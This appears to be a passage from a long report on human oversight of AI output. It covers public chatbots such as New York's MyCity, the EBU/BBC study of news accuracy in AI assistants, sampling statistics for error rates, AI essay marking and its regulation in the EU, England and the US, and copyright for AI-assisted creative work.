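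Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project. At a press conference in late January 2026 about a $12 billion budget gap, he called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had seen the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February, about 22 months after the first report, the city had taken it down and was telling visitors to its page that the beta test had ended and sending them to the city's main website. The administration did not turn against AI in general. By July, City & State New York's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) described it as under pressure both to use more AI and to restrict it.

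### How often AI assistants get the news wrong

Taking down an official chatbot doesn't stop residents from asking ChatGPT about the same rules. Newspapers and public offices don't review the answers a general assistant gives based on their pages, so the only way to learn how it performs is to ask it questions and grade the answers. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, organised a large test of this kind for news.

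*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports a test of the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The organisers based the questions on real searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and did not choose them to provoke errors. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted the block. Without knowing which assistant had produced which answer, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, added opinion and context. An issue counted as significant if, for instance, an inaccuracy could materially mislead a reader.

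At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of answers) and included citing a page that does not support the claim or citing nothing. Accuracy problems followed at 20% and context problems at 14%. Gemini has by far the worst headline figures, but the counts in the appendix complicate that comparison.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual inaccuracy, quotations aside |
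|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had the fewest serious factual errors of the four. It mainly failed to show where its statements came from, which matters a great deal to publishers and to readers who want to check them, but is a different fault from giving false information.

The assistants also had much more trouble with numbers that were still changing than with settled ones. Leaving sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The river level at two in the morning is also a changing number. Yet the assistants declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions.

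The raters worked for broadcasters, which compete with AI assistants for audiences, so they had an interest in the outcome, though project teams checked every significant issue for evidence. The study also had no comparison group, such as human-written summaries marked by the same rules. It tested the free products available in mid-2025, and companies have since replaced those models. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue had already fallen from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one.

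A full new edition has not yet appeared, but the EBU and its members are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, Markowska (2026) describes a Polish replication that produced similar results. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures. The share of people who use chatbots for news each week has risen from 7% to 10%, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Only 4% always or often click through to the original source, compared with 19% for search engines. New York advised users to double-check answers against the links, which few people habitually do.

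### What replaces prior review

An organisation can limit the sources its chatbot uses, usually through retrieval. Software searches an approved collection for passages that match the question, then passes them to the language model with an instruction to answer only from them. ChatEurope (2026), a news service run by European media partners, works this way. Its chatbot searches only articles that editors have put in its database, links to its sources and answers in all 24 official EU languages. It received nearly 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026.

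The team reports that the approach works as long as the articles contain the answer. Getting the model to rely on them instead of its general knowledge was harder than connecting the database. The fastest model left out details, so the team switched to a slower one. Questions that name a topic, a place and a period get the best answers, while vague questions are more likely to retrieve articles from the wrong period. Many users also wanted advice on their own situation, which news articles cannot give. These are the team's own judgements, but they show that even though an editor has checked each article, the model can still pick the wrong one or summarise it badly.

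For questions where a wrong answer could lead someone to break the law or lose money, the organisation can have a lawyer write and approve the answer once, instead of having the model generate it. The software then only has to recognise the question and display the text word for word. New York could have covered the minimum wage, tips, cash and rental assistance with a page or two of such answers. The town on the river could set its chatbot to answer any question about leaving home with the current official warning. The software can still choose the wrong answer. Someone who asks whether he can pay his teenage nephew less may get the standard minimum-wage answer when a special rule applies, so staff should check what people typed before each fixed answer appeared.

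Refusal protects people only if the chatbot refuses the right questions. The news assistants refused almost nothing, including questions they handled badly. MyCity answered dangerous questions in 2024, and in 2025 it turned away people asking about childcare. A chatbot that refuses should also offer a next step, either by passing the conversation to an employee, with the transcript attached so that the resident does not have to start again, or by saying when the office opens. The workload need not be large. ChatEurope receives about 184 messages a day, so passing on one in twenty would mean about nine conversations a day. During a flood at night, though, the conversation has to reach someone who is on duty.

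Staff can only investigate a complaint if the organisation keeps a log with the question, the answer, the passages the software retrieved, the version of the model and the time. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Residents will type medical details and immigration problems into a government chatbot, so the log also needs strict access rules and a deletion date.

Correcting a chatbot's mistake involves both fixing future answers and reaching the people who read the wrong one, though the office may not know who they are. It can search the log for everyone who got the same answer, write to those who gave an address and post a notice for the rest. It can also compensate anyone who lost money, as Air Canada should have done in February 2023. Staff then have to retest old questions in several wordings, because a change to the model or the database can make previously correct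 answers wrong. The New York auditors recommended this kind of structured testing. The technology office replied that it already did this and supplied a one-page summary of a test from 2023.

### What a clean sample proves

An office with a busy chatbot cannot read every answer, but it can read a random sample. Suppose staff check 300 answers out of 100,000 and find no mistakes. If the true error rate is p, the chance that 300 randomly chosen answers are all correct is (1 − p)^300. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance 5%:

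(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If the office checks a sample of 300 answers and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the answers are wrong. With a true error rate of 1%, roughly one such sample in twenty would still contain no errors. For 100,000 answers, the 1% limit means up to about 1,000 could be wrong. The rule of three is a quick way to approximate this limit: after a sample of n answers with no errors, it is about 3/n.

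| Answers checked | Errors found | Upper limit of the error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong answers this allows in 100,000 | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 15 hours |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% | 2,600 | 15 hours |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% | 300 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 100 | 150 hours |

These limits assume that the checkers notice every error in the sample, and people often don't. If they catch 70% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 1.4%, or 1,400 wrong answers. If they catch a third, as the doctors with the AI-drafted messages did, the limit rises to 3,000 wrong answers.

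A sample of all answers can also miss a small topic on which the chatbot is always wrong. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 questions concern rental assistance and the chatbot gets them all wrong. A random sample of 300 has about a 55% chance of containing none of those answers, and the overall error rate of 0.2% would look excellent. The office should therefore sample each high-stakes topic separately. Staff could read all 200 rental assistance answers in ten hours.

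## Teaching, marking and examinations

A wrong exam mark affects one student, and often nobody else has a reason to question it. By contrast, when a government chatbot gives hundreds of residents the same wrong answer, staff can find the pattern in the log. A student should be able to ask somebody why her essay earned 58 rather than 62, even if 58 is the right mark.

Ofqual (2026), the regulator of qualifications and exams in England, describes high-stakes qualifications as a "social contract" between students, educators and society. Deborah Talmi, a Cambridge psychologist who leads a research project on AI marking, argues in a statement from the university's AI programme (ai@cam, 2026) that assessment is also how students "feel seen". Oversight in education therefore has to protect the student being assessed as well as the accuracy of the content, though how much protection is needed depends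 on what the AI is used for.

### Worksheets, tutors and marks

Teaching materials are the easiest AI output to oversee, because a teacher who generates a worksheet on, for example, photosynthesis knows the subject and can correct the worksheet before the lesson. If she misses a mistake, thirty pupils see it, but it does not go on anyone's record. England's Department for Education holds the person who produces a document and their organisation responsible for its quality, whatever tools they used.

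A tutoring system writes to each pupil separately, as a public chatbot does. If thirty pupils each exchange twenty messages with it in a lesson, a teacher reading each message for ten seconds would need 100 minutes. She can only monitor the conversations, by receiving alerts about worrying messages and reading some of the exchanges afterwards. The department's safety standards for AI products in schools therefore require suppliers to filter harmful content and help schools monitor use.

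She would miss some faults even if she read every message. Researchers led by Mei Tan at Stanford gave AI models identical essays with different descriptions of the pupil. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, the models offered some groups more praise and less criticism, which deprives those pupils of advice they could use. The difference was hard to notice in a single comment but clear across hundreds of essays, so a school or supplier would have to compare the feedback that different groups receive to find it. Other faults are visible in individual comments. Larry Berger, who runs the curriculum company Amplify, told Education Week (2026) that AI feedback can contain fundamental teaching mistakes.

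Feedback can improve when an AI suggests comments and a person decides which to pass on. University of Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can’t replace them* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 354 students in which teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard an AI's suggested comments. Students who received these comments revised their essays better than students who received purely human feedback, by about the distance between the 50th and the 70th percentile. The assistants agreed with 88% of the AI's judgements on the marking criteria and corrected the other 12%. The AI may have been right less than 88% of the time, since the assistants may have accepted some of its errors.

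Marking and admissions need the most protection because the output itself determines a student's grade or whether a university admits her, whereas she can ignore a bad explanation from a tutor.

### What the EU will require of the overseer

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists the uses that the law treats as high-risk. Its education entry covers AI systems intended to:

- determine admission or assign people to schools and courses;
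- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a person's learning;
- assess what level of education somebody should receive or can access;
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes essay-marking software and tutoring software that tests a pupil and chooses the next lesson from the result. It probably does not cover a chatbot that explains fractions on request or a worksheet generator. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence a decision, such as one that checks finished marks for differences from the teacher's usual pattern. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

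Article 14 requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The school, as the deployer, must then assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a head of English who oversees essay-marking software, Article 14 means that she must be able to do the following:

| What the law requires | What it could mean for essay marking |
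|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Know that it marks unusual essays badly, and investigate a sudden run of zeros |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Read some essays before looking at the machine's marks |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that 58 is a prediction of what an examiner would give |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Change 58 to 64 without needing the supplier's permission |
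| Intervene or stop the system | Halt marking for the whole year group |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives the person overseeing an AI marking system powers but does not specify how many essays they must read. A school could satisfy much of the article with a well-trained overseer who rarely uses those powers. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for remote biometric identification, not for education.

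Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A college that told its staff to mark final essays with an ordinary chatbot could therefore have to meet obligations written for software companies.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect six days earlier. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, it delayed the Annex III duties by 16 months. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives their new start date as December 2027, so they will not cover the summer 2027 exams. The Act's ban on AI that infers pupils' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons, already applies.

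### Decisions by machine alone

Until December 2027, students in the EU have to rely mainly on data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An admission decision would have such effects, as would a final mark that determines whether somebody gets a degree, but a weekly spelling quiz hardly would.

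An organisation can still decide by machine alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards.

A school is still bound by the rule on automated decisions if somebody merely clicks "approve". European data protection authorities say the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could cover a machine's mark that lecturers almost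 always confirm. The court has not ruled on marking, but a university with no record of lecturers changing marks would find it hard to show that the lecturers make the decisions.

Britain has loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows machines alone to make significant decisions in more circumstances but keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the result. For exams in England, Ofqual's rules matter more.

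### England and the United States

An exam board in England may not use AI as the only marker. Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking" (Gateway Qualifications, *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*). The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves for a qualification. Ofqual said in January 2026 that AI was promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". It reissued its general AI policy (Ofqual, 2024) on 16 July 2026, so exam boards should check the January statements against the newer text. The earlier version of the policy did not count a computer as AI if it applied marking rules that experts had clearly set.

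The rule specifies who must mark but gives much less detail about how. It would achieve little if a human examiner could comply by glancing at the AI's mark and confirming it. Teachers have more freedom when marking work that doesn't count towards a qualification. Department for Education training materials published in June 2025 suggest using AI for low-stakes marking, such as quizzes and homework, with the teacher checking the results.

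In the United States, some state laws reserve teaching for people. A 2024 California law requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications. A 2025 Illinois law bars community colleges from replacing teachers with AI as the sole source of instruction, though teachers may use it to support their courses. These laws concern who teaches, while New York City's guidance for public schools comes closer to marking because it forbids AI to replace educators' decisions, according to EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*.

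The testing programme decides how much of a state test people mark. According to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the Massachusetts education department (DESE), a computer gives every essay in grades 3 to 8 its first score, and trained people also score 10% of them. Every grade 10 essay gets one score from a computer and one from a person. On New Jersey's new tests, people score "unusual" or "borderline" answers, which the contractor expected to be about a quarter of all responses, according to Government Technology's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests*. Around 2016, the state had a person and a machine score every piece of writing and called in a second person if the two scores differed widely.

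Texas and New Jersey stress that their scoring engines are not generative AI. Engineers train these engines on thousands of essays scored by people, and the engines learn to give similar scores. They cannot invent quotations, but they can still give a good essay a zero.

### The Massachusetts essays of 2025

In mid-July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' essays did not match their scores on the state test, the MCAS. The scores were preliminary results, which the state sends to school districts each summer so that they have time to report problems before the scores become final.

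The teacher told the principal and the district, where assistant superintendent Wendy Crocker-Roberge read the essays. She found that two of the scores were off by one and two points. She gave the third essay six points out of seven, while the machine had given it zero. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, says the testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated and had the affected essays rescored. By early August the state had resolved the problem, which it blamed on a temporary technical fault.

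The fault affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or fewer than one in 500, in 145 districts. That is an average of nearly ten essays per district, although the department described it as one or two students per district.

People had rescored a tenth of the essays. If the faulty scores were spread evenly, that sample should have included about 140 of them. Either the faulty scores were concentrated among essays that few people checked, or the checkers saw wrong scores and nobody recognised a pattern. A six-point difference on one essay is a reason to look for others like it, even if human and machine scores agree closely on average. Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% might not be enough for high-stakes results.

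A teacher provided the check that worked. She knew her pupils' writing and could see both their essays and their scores while the scores could still be changed. If the state had sent only final scores, a family would have received a zero with nothing to compare it with.

### How closely AI marks match human ones

In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three general language models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) mark 761 psychology assignments that staff at three British universities had already marked. The models received no marked examples. The researchers tried 27 versions of the instructions on a fifth of the assignments, chose the best for each model and reported results for the other 608.

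| University | Same degree band as the human mark | Average gap, in marks out of 100 | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 55–62% | 5.0–6.3 | 0.58–0.67 |
| Nottingham | 48–57% | 5.1–5.9 | 0.43–0.46 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 34–37% | 8.3–8.6 | 0.34–0.43 |

The ranges are for the three models. A degree band is a class such as a First (70 and above) or an upper second (60 to 69). The correlations measure how similarly the model and the human marker ranked the assignments. Older studies of university marking found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 between two human markers, so at Cambridge, but not at the other two universities, the models agreed with human markers about as well as human markers agree with each other.

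The models were least accurate at the top and bottom of the mark range, where students had most at stake. They pulled marks towards the middle, so two assignments that human markers placed ten marks apart were only about three apart in the models' marking. On average, they gave work that people had marked below 50 11.6 marks too many, and first-class work 11.9 too few. No model became more accurate when told to avoid this or when given the full marking criteria.

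A second AI gives little protection against marking errors, since all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on 19%. Averaging their marks was no more accurate than using the best single model.

Corsi and colleagues compared the AI with one moderated human mark per assignment, so part of the disagreement may be the human marker's error. The students were also volunteers from a single subject, and models that see marked examples might do better. Even so, a university that had tested the software only at Cambridge would have been badly misled about how it marks at Manchester. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI tools gave higher marks than people on average. All three models here gave lower ones, so a department cannot simply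 use another's correction for AI marks.

Unequal effects on different groups are harder to establish. Measurable features of the writing, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11.1% in the human ones. Complex sentences affected only the AI's marks. Writing style varies with language background, so students who write in a second language could lose marks for something that human examiners ignore. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) found more bias between groups than expected in trained scoring systems and identified pupils learning English as a group needing protection. Unequal effects could also arise if AI rarely gives top marks. In an older test at the testing organisation ETS, described by FutureEd, people gave 732 essays the top score of six and GPT-4o gave it to three. This may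 have hurt Asian American pupils in particular, because many of them had earned sixes.

### When a teacher sees the machine's mark first

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the Greek experiment that found teachers correct harsh AI marks less often. The experiment gave 1,339 teachers one pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggested mark too harsh, and 2 for the others. Half of the teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had.

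When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.59 points for those who thought it came from an AI. That raw gap of 0.2 points is about 14%, and after statistical adjustments it was 0.3 points, or 22%, so the effect was modest. When the mark was too generous, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from an AI or a colleague. Younger, highly educated and technically confident teachers deferred most, and they are probably the ones a school would ask to try out the software.

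More strikingly, both groups left much of a three-point error uncorrected even though they had the correct answers. They were judging an invented case for a €0.50 donation to charity. They might take more care over a pupil they knew, but they would have no list of correct answers for a real essay.

Together with the results from the British universities, this is worrying for strong students, because the AI tends to mark them down and teachers are more inclined to leave an AI mark unchanged when it is harsh. Teachers could guard against this by recording their own mark before seeing the AI's.

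It is still unclear whether AI makes teachers treat groups of pupils more or less equally. The registered trial *Teacher Biases and AI* randomises the pupil's name on a script and gives some teachers a deliberately harsh AI assistant.

### Four ways to involve a person

Schools and exam bodies can use AI as a second marker, have people mark a random sample of scripts, have people mark the scripts near a grade boundary, or let students appeal to a person. The table compares the work each option requires for a class of 30 and for a national examination with 500,000 scripts, assuming a person takes 15 minutes to mark an essay. Marking every essay by hand would take 7.5 hours for the class and 125,000 hours for the examination.

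| Design | Class of 30 | 500,000 scripts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person marks everything, then AI does; a person rereads if the degree band differs | 7.5 hours plus 11 to 20 rereadings | 125,000 hours plus 185,000 to 330,000 rereadings | Errors that the person and the AI share |
| AI marks everything; people mark a random 10% | 3 essays | 50,000 scripts, 12,500 hours | Nearly all errors outside the sample |
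| AI marks everything; people mark those near a boundary | About 7 essays | 115,000 scripts, 28,750 hours | Large errors that land far from a boundary |
| AI marks everything; people mark appeals | 0 or 1 essay | About 10,000 scripts, 2,500 hours | Students who don't know they should appeal |

The rereading figures are based on the 34% to 63% agreement in the British study. The boundary row is based on Northside, a San Antonio school district where Texas automatically rescored 23% of reading tests in grades 3 to 8. The appeals row is based on Texas's rate of requests, about 2%.

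#### AI as second marker

This is the only design of the four that clearly satisfies Ofqual, because the student always gets a human mark. It doesn't save any marking time, but the teacher with a class of 30 can use the AI to find an essay she marked badly when tired. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) recommends AI as a "second grader" that flags inconsistencies. With the models in the British study, though, the AI would flag between a third and two-thirds of the class, mostly very good and very weak work, and the teacher would soon ignore the flags. She could instead reread only the essays where her mark and the AI's are unusually far apart. A national board would have to use its own scripts to decide, before the exam, how large a gap should trigger a second reading.

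#### A random share

A random check is almost useless for a class of 30. If two marks are badly wrong, a sample of three misses both about 81% of the time. A national exam board learns a lot by checking 50,000 of 500,000 scripts. If it compares results within each group, it can also learn whether the machine marks some groups or regions differently. But the check helps the other 450,000 students only if the board acts on what it finds.

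Random checks are also easy to cut. New Zealand's qualifications authority says its AI agrees with human markers more than 80% of the time on reading, writing and maths tests. The Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'* cites a teachers' union paper reporting that the number of people checking the marks fell from 100 in 2024 to 34. The union paper also argues that teachers learn the standard by marking. If so, each cut leaves fewer people who could judge whether the AI's marks are right.

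#### Near the boundaries

A small error matters most where it changes a grade, so reading scripts near a boundary is a sensible use of limited time. In 2026 Texas automatically rescored essays, free of charge, for students one point below the next performance level. Rescoring only those just below a boundary favours students.

Rereading only the essays marked near a grade boundary misses large errors. In the British study, an assignment that deserved 75 would typically have received about 63 from the AI. It would lose its First, but nobody would reread it because 63 is three points above the nearest boundary. The AI marks also averaged about 61, just above the line between a lower and an upper second, so people would reread many middling essays and few excellent ones. A teacher with 30 essays can deal with both problems by reading every essay whose AI mark is surprising, either in itself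 or given what she knows about the pupil.

#### Appeal to a person

A pupil can appeal a classroom mark by talking to the teacher after the lesson, though the teacher has to be willing to reread the essay and not just defend the mark she approved. Appeals in national examinations depend on rules and money. Texas school districts must pay $50 for each test they send back for rescoring, unless the score changes. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests on reading tests in 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026.

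People did all the rescoring in 2026, which raised more than 13,300 reading scores. Machines had originally given 58% of those scores and people 42%, although people check only about a quarter of all scores. Marks first given by people therefore also need to be open to appeal, but the figures don't show that people mark worse than machines, because difficult answers may be more likely to go to people. The state points out that fewer than 0.5% of responses changed, but this is not an error rate, since most responses never had a second reading.

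Whether a test gets a second reading depends on the district. Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests, and 34% came back with a higher score. If the other scores did not change, the district owed about $168,000. KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026) describes a smaller district that submitted 597 tests and had 144 scores changed. North East, also in the San Antonio area, submitted none after deciding that rescoring would not improve scores or campus ratings. A pupil there might have a wrong score that her district had no reason to challenge.

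Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they received a mark. According to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026), he warned that appeals would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker. At present a student can request a second human review, in which the reviewer can examine another person's reasoned decision. If AI gave the mark, the person hearing the appeal would be the first human to judge the essay.

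#### What to choose

A teacher with 30 essays that count towards a qualification should mark them herself and use AI afterwards, since the whole job takes a working day. For homework and quizzes, machine marking is reasonable if pupils can see their answers and question the result.

A national body saves more by letting a machine mark first, but the saving per student can be small. Texas estimates that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. With 3.2 million students taking the reading tests, that is about $5 to $6 each. The state also says results would arrive later. In Massachusetts, a delay could have left the Lowell teacher less time to find the error. A state that lets the machine mark first should combine random checks with boundary checks, investigate every large disagreement and send teachers the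 essays along with the provisional scores. It should also drop the $50 fee for unsuccessful challenges, because districts that face it will send back only the essays whose scores they expect to change.

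## Creative work: human authorship and control

A pupil who gets zero for an essay that deserved six can point to the marking criteria, but a novel can't be checked that way. An editor can tell a novelist that an AI-drafted chapter is dull or contradicts an earlier one, but no record shows whether a fictional lighthouse keeper should have left his island. People who object to AI in creative work mostly want to know who made the choices, such as whether the keeper leaves or where the light falls in a picture.

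Approving a finished work is different from making the creative choices in it. An art director at a publishing house has editorial control when she rejects nine covers and accepts the tenth, but the illustrator who made it gets the credit. When software makes the cover, there is no illustrator, and whoever typed the request and picked the result may claim the credit. Copyright officials, Hollywood unions and prize organisers have each had to decide when that claim is justified.

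### What the Copyright Office counts as authorship

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress on copyright law, published a report on 29 January 2025 on whether copyright can protect what generative AI produces. According to the Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), it can do so only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so anyone may write about a lighthouse keeper who gives up his post.

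Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) lists four ways a person can contribute to a work made with AI. The first is to use AI as an aid. Having AI remove an unwanted object from a picture, or suggest ideas for a work one then writes oneself, does not necessarily limit copyright protection. Reed Smith adds the examples of colour correction and de-blurring in films. The Copyright Office contrasts these uses with AI as "a stand-in for human creativity" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

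Prompting is the second and most disputed contribution. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not make the user an author, however detailed they are. It tried a long prompt for a photograph of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes details that the system added without being prompted, including a hand and the clothes under the robe. Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* gives two more of the Office's reasons: systems may leave out what the user asked for, and the same prompt can produce a different picture each time.

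Repeated prompting does not earn a copyright, in the U.S. Copyright Office's view. The Office compared the claim that it does to the "sweat of the brow" argument that hard work earns a copyright, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Feist*, a 1991 case about a telephone directory. According to Mondaq, the Office took its emphasis on control from disputes over joint authorship, in which courts ask how much control each contributor had. By that logic, a client who describes the portrait she wants is not its author.

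The third contribution is the user's own work, if people can still perceive it in the output. The last is selecting, arranging or modifying what the AI produced. The Copyright Alliance notes that the selection, arrangement or modification must be at least minimally creative, and that copyright then covers only that human part.

Sookman (2025), a Canadian copyright lawyer, accepts most of the report but calls its conclusion on prompts "too broadly stated". His objection has some merit, since photographers own their pictures without controlling everything in them, such as the clouds. The Office would answer that a photographer chooses the lens, angle and moment, whereas a prompter leaves the equivalent choices to the system. Because that answer depends on how closely the software follows instructions, the Office limited its conclusion to current technology. It did not ask for a new rule on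 this point because it found existing law sufficient to deal with AI-generated works (Privacy World, 2025).

### Thaler's lawsuit and Allen's

The best-known case dealt with the easiest question, whether a work can be copyrighted when no human is claimed as its author. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system he called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as the sole author and himself only as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed. As Knobbe Martens explains, the court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author even though it never defines "author".

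Thaler then asked the Supreme Court whether copyright can cover AI output made "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person" (Artificial Inventor Project, *Thaler v Perlmutter*). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, reports that the Court declined to hear the appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment. This ended the case and left the appeal ruling in place without endorsing it. Because Thaler had claimed no creative part in the picture, no judge had to decide how much human contribution copyright requires.

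*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises that issue. Jason Allen made *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with the image generator Midjourney and won a prize with it at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He says he entered at least 624 prompts and then edited the picture. The Office refused to register the work after he declined its request to leave the Midjourney material out of his claim. Allen sued, and on 25 August 2025 he asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The government filed a cross-motion, and Allen replied on 16 January 2026, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. That source had listed no ruling by the end of August.

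The number of attempts Allen made can be used to argue for or against his authorship. Rejecting hundreds of pictures shows taste and persistence, which may not be enough, but a wedding photographer also takes hundreds of frames and owns the copyright in the one she prints. The difference, if there is one, is that she had some control over every frame before she took it. Allen would say that he did too, because each prompt responded to the last picture. The court will have to decide whether steering a system in this way is expression or only a more persistent form of commissioning.

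### One illustrated story, part by part

Suppose a writer publishes a 24-page picture book about the lighthouse keeper and uses AI throughout. The table applies the Office's tests to the book. Its entries are interpretations of the report, since the Office decides each case on its facts.

| Part of the book | What the writer did | What copyright covers |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and most of the text | Asked a chatbot for ten plots, picked one and wrote the story herself | All of the text she wrote |
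| Description of a storm, page 9 | Prompted it and printed it unchanged | None of the wording |
| Dialogue, page 14 | Rewrote most of a generated draft | Her lines, but not the generated ones she kept |
| Ten pictures | Prompted each up to sixty times and took the best | None of the pictures taken singly |
| Cover | Uploaded her own ink drawing for the AI to colour | The drawing, as far as it is still visible |
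| Picture of the wreck | Repainted the sea and added a boat by hand | Her sea and her boat |
| Scanned pages | Had the AI remove dust | Everything it covered before |
| The book as a whole | Decided the order of the pictures and set them against the text | The arrangement |

A rival could sell the ten pictures as posters but could not reprint the book. The US Copyright Office made a similar decision in February 2023 about *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with Midjourney images. It registered the author's text and her arrangement of words and pictures, but not the individual images.

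Page 14 is the hardest part to judge. Changing two commas would not make the writer an author of the dialogue, while replacing every line would make her the author of all of it, but the report gives no percentage in between. Page 9 shows how different authorship is from review. The writer could spend an afternoon checking that storms at sea behave as described. That would be full human review, but it would not make her the author of the paragraph.

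### What screenwriters and studios decide

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union for American film and television writers, secured rules on AI in the contract that ended its 2023 strike. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reproduces these rules, which form Article 72. They state that AI is not a writer, so nothing it produces is "literary material", the contract's term for the writing that earns writers fees and credits.

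Article 72 lets a studio generate a screenplay with AI but makes the script worth very little to the studio. The guild's summary, that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", makes this sound like a ban. If a company hands Writer A an AI screenplay and orders a rewrite, it must pay at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus the supplement due when a writer starts from nothing, rather than the lower rewrite fee. The AI draft does not count as source material when the guild settles the credits, and it cannot deprive Writer A of the separated rights, which are certain rights in the story that the writer of original material keeps. If Writer B later rewrites A's script, B gets the rewrite fee and A's version counts towards the credit.

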